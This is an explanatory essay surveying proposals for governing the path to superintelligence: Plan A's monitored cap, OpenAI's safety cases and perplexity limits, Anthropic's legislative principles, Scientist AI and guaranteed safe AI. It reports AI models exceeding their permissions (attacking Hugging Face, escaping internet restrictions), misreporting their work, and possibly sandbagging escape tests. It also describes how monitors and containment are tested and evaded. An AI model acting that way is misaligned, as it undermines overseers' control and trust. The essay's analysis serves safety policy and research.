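Kokotajlo expects the first AIs developed under the plan to be somewhat misaligned, so the plan initially relies on control. AIs from several companies would watch everything each AI does, and separate teams would train AIs to evade the monitoring so that people can find and fix weaknesses in it. Alexander adds that the data centres would have such slow outside connections that copying a model out would take decades. He thinks these measures could contain an AI as good as the best human experts, but not a superintelligence.

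With these defences in place, researchers change the training, see how the AIs change, and use interpretability (methods for working out what happens inside a model) to find out why. Kokotajlo thinks a couple of years of this and a huge investment could produce AIs that are honest and fairly well understood. Their alignment would not be robust, since nobody could be sure they would stay honest in completely new situations or build honest successors. But they would work sincerely on finding something better. They might design AIs that people can understand from the ground up, or even prove that a system will always behave as intended.

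In Alexander's description, people give the expert-level AIs final control over dangerous things such as nuclear weapons once they are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, perhaps around 2040. This prevents a leader from using the weapons in a coup, while people continue to run ordinary policy. The standard for building superintelligence is higher, and people must first have an alignment plan that will provably work for a system that capable.

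Until the handover, the US and China decide together and raise the ceiling at the same time and rate. Other countries take part without a full vote. After the handover, decisions are based mostly on the AIs' advice. If the AIs say they need until 2100 to be sure, Alexander thinks people should wait until 2100. So Plan A also ends in a handover, but people have ten years to prepare for it and much stronger evidence about the AIs they are trusting.

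For the steps beyond the cap, Kokotajlo suggests a "chain of trust". People deeply trust one AI and give it enough resources to design a successor that is better in every way, and that successor designs the next. Other plans rely on the same induction. Ten years of work should make the first system far more reliable, but at each later step the judge must still assess a system more capable than itself. A proof that the successor is aligned would help enormously, but researchers would still face the obstacles to producing one, including Löb's theorem. Kokotajlo is suitably tentative about whether anyone can prove this for future designs: "Maybe you can, or maybe you almost can".

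The steps also become much faster. Developers spend several years approaching a level they could have reached in one, but in the scenario an intelligence explosion starts soon after the 2040 handover. Alexander says that this is just for narrative flow and that the AIs should take as long as they need. If the steps came quickly, people would depend almost entirely on AI checkers, because an AI running at 100 times human speed could spend the equivalent of eight years examining its successor in a single month.

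Before the cap rises, people can respond to bad results by keeping it in place. Plan A also makes progress reversible if the agreement fails. The US and China could each hold kill switches for the other's new data centres. Alternatively, each could build its new data centres where the other could destroy them without bloodshed. For example, the US could build in Mongolia and China in Canada. These measures are designed for a dispute between governments. They might also stop a misaligned AI, but not one that had already disabled the switches or copied itself elsewhere. Once AIs control the weapons, recovering from a mistake depends largely on whether the AIs accept correction.

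### Whether the agreement would happen and last

The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at between 5% and 20%. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has already revised his estimate. Even if governments adopt the plan, he sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together, these figures imply a 4% to 17% chance that governments adopt the plan and the world avoids catastrophe. He supports the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Overall, he thinks people won't solve alignment in time.

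A reader of the launch post argues that the scenario takes too much political change for granted. By 2028, American leaders would have to believe that a race to superintelligence is under way and that AI policy has to include China. The reader thinks leaders who believed this would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave something so dangerous in private hands. The scenario also assumes exceptional leadership, because its US government makes only good decisions.

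AI Futures has a better answer on China. In the scenario, China shares many American fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He says Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing the US would also slow China. This approach would be easier to start than a treaty, but it would provide ten years only if China eventually joined or stayed far enough behind.

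Semafor reports that some accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, reject the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", and the scenario's forecasts support him, with the economy growing by about 85% a year in 2032–33. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs. Governments limit growth to about one doubling a year by selling permits for computing power and robots, and the revenue pays for a "citizens' dividend".

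The argument for such growth is that AI workers can do everything human workers can and double in number once or twice a year, so the whole economy grows at roughly that rate once they outnumber people. This is plausible only if energy, materials and construction can keep up. Slower growth would shrink the dividend but probably wouldn't harm the alignment work much, since that needs only part of the economy's computing power.

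Fast economic growth could also endanger the agreement. Alexander calculates that if the US economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the US would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years, which could start another arms race. Both countries would therefore have to limit growth as well as AI capability, and check each other's compliance.

The researcher Tom Davidson raises a more serious problem, which he calls "dry tinder". Under Plan A, the world keeps building chips but doesn't let companies use them for an intelligence explosion. If the agreement broke down, companies could switch the chips to AI research. Kokotajlo says they might then have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as they would have had without a deal. If Larsen's relationship also holds for increases, 100 times as many chips would make an explosion about 36 times as fast, so one that would have taken a year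 in 2029 would take about ten days.

This is why the plan calls for destroying the new chips if the agreement fails. But by the mid-2030s most people would live on income from AI, so destroying the chips would be an economic disaster. Both countries would therefore have a strong reason to keep the agreement, and an equally strong reason to resist if the other tried to enforce the penalty. Larsen suggests studying a version of Plan A that mainly limits computing power instead of algorithms. Fewer chips would then exist if the agreement failed, and the limits would be easier to enforce, but there would be fewer AIs to do alignment research.

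Alexander doubts that any version could last for many decades. The US and Russia kept their nuclear arms treaties going for a few decades, but New START expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Hidden AI projects would keep advancing, and eventually a university's computers might be enough to train a dangerous system. He also worries that a long delay leaves people exposed to nuclear war and pandemics that aligned AI could help prevent. Kokotajlo says the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Alexander's reasons make that much less reassuring, because the pressure on the consortium to raise the cap would grow each year, whether or not researchers were ready. A complete halt to development would face much of the same pressure.

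### Whether the AIs would be wise enough

When the cap rises, people will rely on AIs to judge moral and strategic questions that no experiment can settle. Some readers doubt that the AIs will be philosophically competent enough. One of the scenario's authors agrees that making them so may be very difficult and won't happen by default, and he wishes the group had thought about it more carefully. His main reply is that many people would have years to work on the problem with AIs at about human level.

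That is an advantage over a rushed handoff, but those years help only if people can recognise good philosophical judgement. An AI with poor judgement could sincerely conclude that it was ready to align a superintelligence, and expert-level copies trained in the same way might all agree. The consortium could keep the cap in place if it noticed the problem, but that would require people to find a flaw in arguments that had convinced nearly all of their best advisers.

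## OpenAI's proposals for thresholds and safety cases

Plan A needs governments to agree on a cap and enforce it. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits among themselves and exceed them only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. It had already published guidelines for written safety arguments before training runs. Both followed a few months in which the company repeatedly had to stop work because its models misbehaved.

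### When OpenAI stopped

OpenAI gave some of its staff a model built for very long tasks, and during use people saw it misbehave in ways that the company's tests had missed. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access in response, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

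Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that in July an OpenAI model attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face while trying to complete a task. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its upcoming GPT-6 Astra might have "critical" hacking ability, the top level in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it uses to track dangerous capabilities. OpenAI paused work on Astra until it could meet stricter security rules. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 18 August, OpenAI said its largest planned training run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.

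Meeting the stricter rules caused significant costs and delays to research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). So OpenAI will accept such losses after a serious incident, but it might not do so after a bad test result that nobody outside the company knew about.

The improved containment soon failed. In September, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models.

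OpenAI then cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, this time because of its test results. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and worse about continuing tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

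The cancellation is the best evidence that OpenAI will act on its own tests, but the decision was fairly easy. Altman described it as part of the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users. A model that lies about its work is a bad product as well as a misaligned one. Withholding a scheming model would cost OpenAI far more, because such a model might be an excellent product. OpenAI also hoped to reuse the cancelled model's base for further training. By 17 November, about seven weeks later, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) was comparing Astra 6.2 with its rivals.

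### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI wants developers to write structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticised AI safety cases for mostly justifying systems after developers had built them. That criticism applies less to OpenAI's proposal, because developers would write the document while they could still change the training.

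The technical guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three*. On alignment, developers should avoid rewarding a model for getting a high score in ways they did not intend. AI agents and people would look for flawed tasks in the training data, and graders would penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Developers would also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a rate at which this blocks further progress. Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, because rewarding a model for what it writes there could teach it to hide its reasoning.

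For containment, developers should use partly trained versions of the model to attack its sandbox, the isolated environment it runs in. They should use the same method to test every service the model can reach. They should keep records of the agents' actions in storage that nobody can edit, so that an agent can't hide what it did.

A live monitoring system should alert a person on call and automatically pause a run before it does harm. OpenAI already has part of this. Since August, it has used classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. Help Net Security reports that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff should pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that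 the alert was false. In that hour, an agent running at 50 times human speed, as Greenblatt imagines, would do 50 hours of human work.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under the guidelines, several senior managers should review each training run's safety case, including a head of research or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for its safety case and for any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

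These vetoes give named people the authority to halt the work, which most plans don't do. But those people all work for the company, which could replace a manager who used the veto too often. The Superalignment team lost its influence in much the same way when Sutskever stopped coming to work.

Another guideline is that developers should be able to trace everything they used a misaligned model for, such as generating training data or grading other models' answers, so that they can undo its influence on later systems. This is especially relevant to a series of successors, because without such records developers might retrain the faulty model but leave its faults in its successor.

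OpenAI calls a fully rigorous safety case an "aspirational north star". Aviation and nuclear engineers can test components separately and estimate how often each will fail. AI developers are less able to do this because each new level of capability brings complex, unfamiliar behaviour. Most of the guidelines are therefore practices that a developer can adopt and check off, whereas a safety case also has to argue that those practices are enough. A company could follow every guideline and still have little idea how likely its next run was to produce a scheming model. The debate-based sketch by Buhl and her co-authors comes closer to making that argument, but nobody can complete it yet.

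### Reviews at each stage

The September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a wider system with three stages. Researchers first train and test a model in isolation, then employees use it for practical work, and finally the company releases it. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage.

During training, when OpenAI knows least about a model's alignment, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, and it gives frontier models no live internet access. As a model gains more access, the company has to rely more on alignment and on controls built into the products. It now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools.

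Several layers are used so that one can fail without disaster. If three layers each miss a dangerous action 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three will miss it once in a thousand cases. But a misaligned model may try to evade all the layers at once, and a trick that works on one monitor may also work on another.

OpenAI tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, break out, or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This is a good way to find weaknesses people would miss, if the models are really trying. OpenAI doubts it could catch Astra holding back, so a failed escape attempt is weaker evidence than it seems that the containment works.

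Internal use is the most important stage for the transition because a model at that stage helps to build its successor. Reviewers could then check whether the model's research is trustworthy as well as whether the model can escape. OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" oversee them, which leaves the company a lot of discretion.

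### A limit on how far AI can exceed people

Safety cases deal with one training run at a time. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Altman and Brockman discuss where the whole process should end and propose two principles for standards that all leading developers would share.

OpenAI's first proposal is to set limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that developers should pass each capability threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

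The limits would apply even to a perfectly aligned AI, because an AI far beyond people's understanding may also be beyond their control. This is a change from 2023, when the Superalignment team's purpose was to align systems that people could not evaluate. In effect, Altman and Brockman want to cap the supervision gap. Unlike Plan A's cap, OpenAI's limit would let AI surpass people, but only by a limited amount.

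A limit set relative to human capability depends on whether that capability includes help from AI. An overseer with good AI assistants can judge much more than one without. If this counts as growth in human capability, each improvement in the assistants would justify raising the limit, and people might end up depending on assistants they couldn't check.

Altman and Brockman want the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. This is a sensible place to start, since developers can already measure monitorability. In a post accompanying the essay, reprinted in full in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman says he expects monitorability and alignment to be the main constraints for now. Society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people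 it wants AI to be. He calls the proposal "a high-level idea" and says the details will matter a lot.

### How perplexity works

A threshold needs a measurement. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, together with other evaluations, and call it their closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads the text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

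log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity = e^(log-perplexity).

*Understanding perplexity in language model evaluation* works through a short text in which the model assigns the three correct words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their logarithms are −0.693, −1.204 and −1.609, so the log-perplexity is 3.507/3, or 1.169, and the perplexity is e^1.169, or about 3.2. On average, the model's uncertainty is equivalent to choosing at random among about three words. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

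Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for this measure a week earlier in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he published OpenAI's own scores, measured on its internal code. The percentages in the table are geometric averages, calculated on the assumption that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Average probability given to the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki links to this level |
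|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Further major abilities, which nobody can yet name |

Pachocki gives several reasons for using perplexity. Ordinary benchmarks eventually stop being informative because models get nearly everything right, whereas OpenAI has tracked perplexity for years. Perplexity also measures the initial training on text, which he regards as the main source of new and surprising abilities, with later training mostly bringing out what is already there. Developers can also predict a large model's perplexity fairly well from much smaller training runs, so they would usually know in advance whether a run would cross a limit.

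He worries most that AI will start to improve this initial training. Once OpenAI's models reached about 0.76, they began solving one open mathematical problem after another. He thinks something similar could happen in pre-training research as soon as 2027. AI would also help with alignment and monitoring, but he doubts that work in those areas could keep up.

A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on computing power, the usual measure in AI regulation, because it would account for better algorithms as well as bigger computers. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Genewein and colleagues estimate, a fixed limit on computing power would in two years let developers train models that would take nine times as much computing power today. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus makes roughly this argument in a personal capacity, though he isn't sure perplexity is exactly the right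 measure.

### Whether it would work as a limit

Altman and Brockman want to limit AI's ability relative to people, which perplexity doesn't measure. Giving people the same test wouldn't help much, because an excellent engineer may be bad at guessing the next token of a program. A perplexity score also doesn't show whether people can still follow a model's plans. Pachocki concedes that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about, and that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score.

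Developers could try to calibrate the perplexity limit by testing a model's monitorability each time it reached a new score, then setting the limit at the score where monitors began to miss too much. But the real limit would then be on monitorability, and developers would use perplexity only to decide when to test.

Equal improvements in perplexity also don't mean equal gains in ability. Some of any text is impossible to predict, so the score has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor were 0.60, a model at 0.80 would have to improve by 0.10 to halve its distance from the floor, but only by another 0.05 to halve it again. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to correspond to larger increases in intelligence, so a limit that looked cautious might be much too loose.

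Loss per token is hard to compare across companies because their models divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a 100-byte passage equally well, each with a total loss of 20 nats, a model that splits the passage into 25 tokens scores 0.8 per token, while one that splits it into 20 scores 1.0. That difference is about as large as the improvement from GPT-3.5 to a score of 0.8. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead gives both models the same score, about 0.29 bits per byte.

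Microsoft has already shown that a direct comparison is possible. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, who reports a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft used the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test text. Suleyman calls that access a special case and suggests using bits per byte and different test sets for wider comparisons.

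The choice of text matters too. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from private code. Pachocki notes that code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. A developer could exploit this to stay within a limit by training on less of whatever the test contained. A shared test would also have to stay secret, since a model that had seen the answers would score too well.

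Perplexity is worst at measuring gains from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they were released almost three years apart. Nearly all of the progress between them came from later training and the move to reasoning models. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to go beyond GPT-4's perplexity, the agreement would have allowed GPT-5.2. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases ability without lowering perplexity.

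Perplexity is still worth measuring despite this serious gap. OpenAI wants to use other evaluations alongside it, and OpenAI's safety cases apply to the kind of training that perplexity misses. Cotra calls perplexity a natural thing to track and base limits on. It would probably work best as an early warning, with other tests used to determine whether a company could continue.

### What is missing

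OpenAI has named a measurement, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date. The closest he comes to a limit is the range from 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to have shared rules for testing models in that range, and to have critically examined the safety cases for them, by the time anyone first uses them. That may be soon, because OpenAI already has an internal model that scores better than GPT-6.2.

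The milestone for passing the limit is also vague. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, but he doesn't say how well it would have to work. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify how anyone would measure the milestone or who would verify it. Altman and Brockman's essay doesn't supply these details and, according to Diario TI, sets out no consequence for a company that breaks the rules.

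There is also no method for choosing the limit. Safety researchers could identify the point at which monitoring stops working, but that wouldn't settle how much smarter than people AI should be, a question Altman and Brockman leave to society. The companies would have conflicting interests, because any limit that stopped the leader would let its rivals catch up.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, which could fill some of these gaps by choosing a common test and checking the results. OpenAI has also called for international standards. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that the company said in September that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement until it can be done safely, and that the decision should depend partly on "informed democratic choices". But the November essay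 gives governments no specific role, so for now the limits would depend on companies keeping their promises to one another.

### Anthropic's call for law

Companies can later weaken such promises, as Anthropic did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy once committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported at the time. A company without a lead is under the most pressure to neglect safety, so the exception covers the cases where the promise would have mattered most.

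Anthropic has since put more emphasis on the law. In June, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing and a government agency with the power to block dangerous models, much as regulators inspect aircraft. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the rules would apply only to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic wants regulators to eventually replace the computing threshold with one based on capabilities.

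In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI progress should slow down enough for safety to keep up. A second part, which appeared a few hours before OpenAI's essay on 30 November, sets out five principles for legislation. As listed in La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, they are:

- risk assessments before companies train a model, use it internally or release it;
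- independent tests, with the power to block models that pose an unacceptable risk;
- outside evaluators inside each company, with access similar to an employee's;
- a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop its successor;
- capability thresholds that companies can pass only with matching safeguards.

The last principle is close to OpenAI's, and Amodei has welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure. The companies differ mainly on who decides. OpenAI proposes an agreement between developers, while Amodei thinks self-regulation is not enough and proposes an enforcer, though he does not give a numerical threshold. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic prefers capability tests to perplexity without naming a specific test, and he wants it to publish its own perplexity scores. He concedes that securities law may prevent this until 14 December, when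 the quiet period after Anthropic's stock market listing ends.

The waiting period is the most original of the five, because nobody has to measure intelligence to enforce it. It would also limit hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling of AI ability comes faster than the last. If each doubling requires a new model, a 90-day wait allows only about four doublings a year. Ability could still grow about sixteenfold in that time, but no faster. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day trial version, which would allow up to 26 doublings a year and so would do very little to slow such growth. A wait also ends on schedule, whatever people have learned during it, so it can't replace a threshold.

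Anthropic chose on its own to delay pre-training its next model from November to January and to move more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and safety. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, which makes it better evidence of restraint than OpenAI's pauses. But the six-week delay is short, and Anthropic still released two new frontier models in November, as reported in the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Anthropic's stock market filing also says that the call to pace the frontier doesn't describe the company's own development or release timelines.

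Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he names no finding that would change his mind.

On 3 December, Mowshowitz objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* to this position's assumption that excellent work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptably small. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but argues that more care doesn't help people recognise a failure once a model is far enough ahead of them. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill that would ban AI too powerful for people to control.

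## Plans that avoid building a superhuman agent

OpenAI and Amodei both want checks before developers build more capable AI agents. Some researchers would rather get superhuman help from a different kind of system. One proposal is an AI that only predicts and explains. If it has no goals, developers don't have to make sure it keeps the right ones or lets people switch it off. Another proposal is to let an AI act only when someone can prove the action is safe, so its motives matter much less.

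Either approach would reduce the number of properties that an AI has to keep as it passes human level. A predictor would still need to be honest and have sound judgement. An AI whose behavior is proven safe could lack both, as long as the proof covers everything it does. But developers would then have to get other things right, such as the predictor's training or the description of the world that the proof relies on.

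### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, thinks current training gives models goals by accident. Models learn from text by people who want to survive and get their way, and reinforcement learning then rewards the models for getting results. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that learns to explain the world instead of acting in it. Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop it.

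The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data. An inference machine then answers questions with probabilities, weighting each theory by how likely it is to be true. People could use the system for scientific research, including research on how to build superintelligence safely. They could also use it as a guardrail that checks an agent's proposed actions and blocks the dangerous ones.

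*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wants to install a software patch. Suppose the patch might crash a hospital's network. One theory, with a weight of 90%, is that the patch works on all the hospital's machines, and it implies a 0.1% chance of a crash. The other, with a weight of 10%, is that the patch conflicts with some older machines, and it implies a 4.1% chance. The overall estimate is

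0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 4.1% = 0.5%.

A system that used only its favourite theory would have said 0.1%.

The guardrail compares this estimate with the risk of doing nothing. In Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, it blocks an action that would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a limit, α. (The odds of something with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that.) If the chance of a crash without the patch is 0.1%, the increase is

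ln(0.005/0.995) − ln(0.001/0.999) ≈ 1.61.

With α set at 1, the guardrail blocks any action that would multiply the odds of harm by more than about 2.7, including this patch. Engineers then test the patch on several older machines without trouble, which lowers the weight of the second theory to 2.5%. The estimated risk falls to 0.2% and the increase in log-odds falls to 0.69, which is below α, so the guardrail allows the patch.

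A limit on each action doesn't limit the total risk. Ten permitted actions that each double the odds of harm would raise a 0.1% risk to about 50%. The 2026 paper therefore also sets a threshold for the harm that the whole guarded system may cause.

### Training a predictor without goals

The 2026 paper is LawZero's formal safety case for the predictor, and it relies on two features of the training. The first is that the training data separate facts from claims. If somebody writes that a drug is safe, the data record that they made the claim, and the predictor estimates separately whether the drug is safe. The predictor can then learn that people fear death or flatter each other without learning to do the same.

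The other feature is that training never rewards the predictor for what its answers cause. Suppose it predicts that a bank will probably fail, customers rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. If developers rewarded the predictor for being right, it could learn to make self-fulfilling predictions. LawZero would instead train it on a fixed set of data. Developers could add the bank's failure to a later predictor's training data, but they could not use it to reward this one.

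Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by chance. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the probability of this is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that do equally well on the training objective, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

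Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. If a plot succeeds only when the predictor underestimates the danger on 20 questions, and each underestimate has an independent 5% chance, the plot has about a one in 10²⁶ chance of success. But the mistakes could have a common cause. If 5% of predictors had a flaw that made them underestimate the danger on all 20 questions, R would be 5%. Bengio and colleagues argue that such patterns are rare and that nothing in training favours them, but they haven't measured either error rate.

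The predictor might also contain information that its answers don't reveal. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a model that predicts what a bank's security camera will show. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may correctly predict a normal picture even though it has information about the burglary. Getting a model to report such information is called eliciting latent knowledge.

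With Scientist AI, people would ask whether someone is robbing a bank rather than what the security camera will show. The system would also have to state the claims its answer depends on, and training would penalise inconsistent probabilities. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. One limit acknowledged in the safety case is that knowledge the system can't put into words might stay hidden. This is a serious gap for an AI with a qualitative advantage over humans, which may have a lot of such knowledge.

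### More computing power, and what exists so far

The 2025 paper claims that Scientist AI becomes safer with more computing power, whereas current systems seem to become more prone to deception. Scientist AI's training objective has a single best solution, the probabilities that follow from the data and the starting assumptions, and more computing power should bring the predictor closer to it.

This helps with errors of calculation but not with missing data. Suppose a new chemical process has run 100 times without an explosion, and the predictor initially considered every explosion rate equally likely. The correct estimate of the risk on the next run is 1/102, or about 1%, however much computing power the predictor has. If the true risk is 3%, only more evidence can reveal it. The safety case has the same limitation, because it covers only dangers that can be foreseen from the data.

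LawZero's published work on Scientist AI is still mainly theoretical. The safety case sets requirements for separating facts from claims but gives no finished algorithm to do it. It also does not cover misuse, malicious prompts or groups of predictors that interact. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, LawZero started with $30 million and just over a dozen researchers. Bengio's plan was to demonstrate the method using open-source models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading systems.

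### Turning a predictor into an agent

A programmer could turn a good predictor into an agent with a short loop. The program lists 1,000 possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve some goal, takes the most promising action, and repeats. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes agency as resting on intelligence, goals and the means to act. LawZero wants to limit the goals and the means to act, but anyone who runs the predictor can add them back.

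Bengio now treats the option of turning Scientist AI into an agent as an advantage. The biggest practical objection to Scientist AI used to be that customers want agents, and he told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that the same honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The agent's goals would be in code that people can inspect, which is better than having them hidden in a neural network, and the predictor would check each action before the agent took it. But the published safety case explicitly leaves out the safety of agents built on the predictor, so the safety argument is least complete for the most useful version.

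An agent also makes the guardrail more likely to fail, because it searches for plans that the guardrail will approve. If the guardrail misses one harmful plan in 1,000, and its misses are independent, an agent that tries 1,000 harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) uses its theorems to argue that a Scientist AI can't reliably filter out every harmful prompt to a more powerful agent. Bengio agrees that a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. The paper then questions the need for the untrusted agent, since the guardrail would be just as capable and probably cost about as much to run.

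The 2025 paper answers that society may build dangerous agents anyway, in which case a trustworthy guardrail would be better than none. That is a good reason to develop guardrails, but in that role Scientist AI would make superhuman agents safer rather than replace them.

The predictor itself does not prevent a user from removing the guardrail. The 2025 paper warns that some people may deliberately release AI that tries to preserve itself, because they misjudge the risk or because they want to. Developers would therefore have to protect the trained predictor from theft, and governments would have to restrict what people build with it. Besides proposing this design, Bengio told CBS News in November 2026 that companies and governments should stop developing ever more capable AI (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

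### Guaranteed safe AI

Engineers don't approve a bridge just because nobody has managed to break it yet. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. They want something similar for AI. Their approach has three components:

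- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For example, suppose an AI controls the temperature of a chemical reactor. In the world model, the controller removes 20% of any deviation from the target each minute, and outside disturbances change the temperature by at most one degree. The specification is that the reactor stays within ten degrees of the target.

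Another AI claims that the deviation will never exceed five degrees. The verifier only has to confirm that the reactor starts within that range and that one more minute can't take it outside:

0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5.

It follows that the reactor stays within the range forever. This covers infinitely many sequences of disturbances, which no amount of testing could do.

Finding a suitable guarantee for a power grid controlled by a neural network might take a powerful AI and a huge search, but checking it can take far less computation. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the current thesis of a British research programme she directs, proposes leaving the search to AI and keeping the checker small enough to trust. Even a scheming AI could then do useful work, because a false proof would fail the check. The Löbian obstacle also matters less, because the proof is about what the controller does rather than whether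 an AI's own reasoning is sound.

### Whether the world can be specified

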